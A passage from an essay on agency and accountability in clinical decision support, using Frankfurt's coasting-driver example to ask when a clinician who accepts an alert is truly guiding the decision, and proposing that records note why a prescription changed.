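Guiding an action also falls between causing it and having authority over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* points out that some philosophers think a person can guide an action without having started it. Harry Frankfurt's 1978 example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He may be content with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, yet he is guiding the car because he is ready to intervene. A clinician who accepts a recommendation unchanged can be guiding the decision in the same way, but only if she is paying attention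 and ready to reject it. If she would have clicked "accept" whatever the screen had said, she was not guiding the decision, although her signature would look the same.

Suppose the child comes back three days later with pneumonia. The record shows the clinical officer's name and no antibiotic. A reviewer could tell who had the authority, but not whether the alert changed the officer's mind, whether she listened to the chest again or what she told the mother. Penda's software already stores the color of each alert and the prescription before and after it. If the officer also wrote one line saying why she changed the prescription, the record would have most of what is missing.
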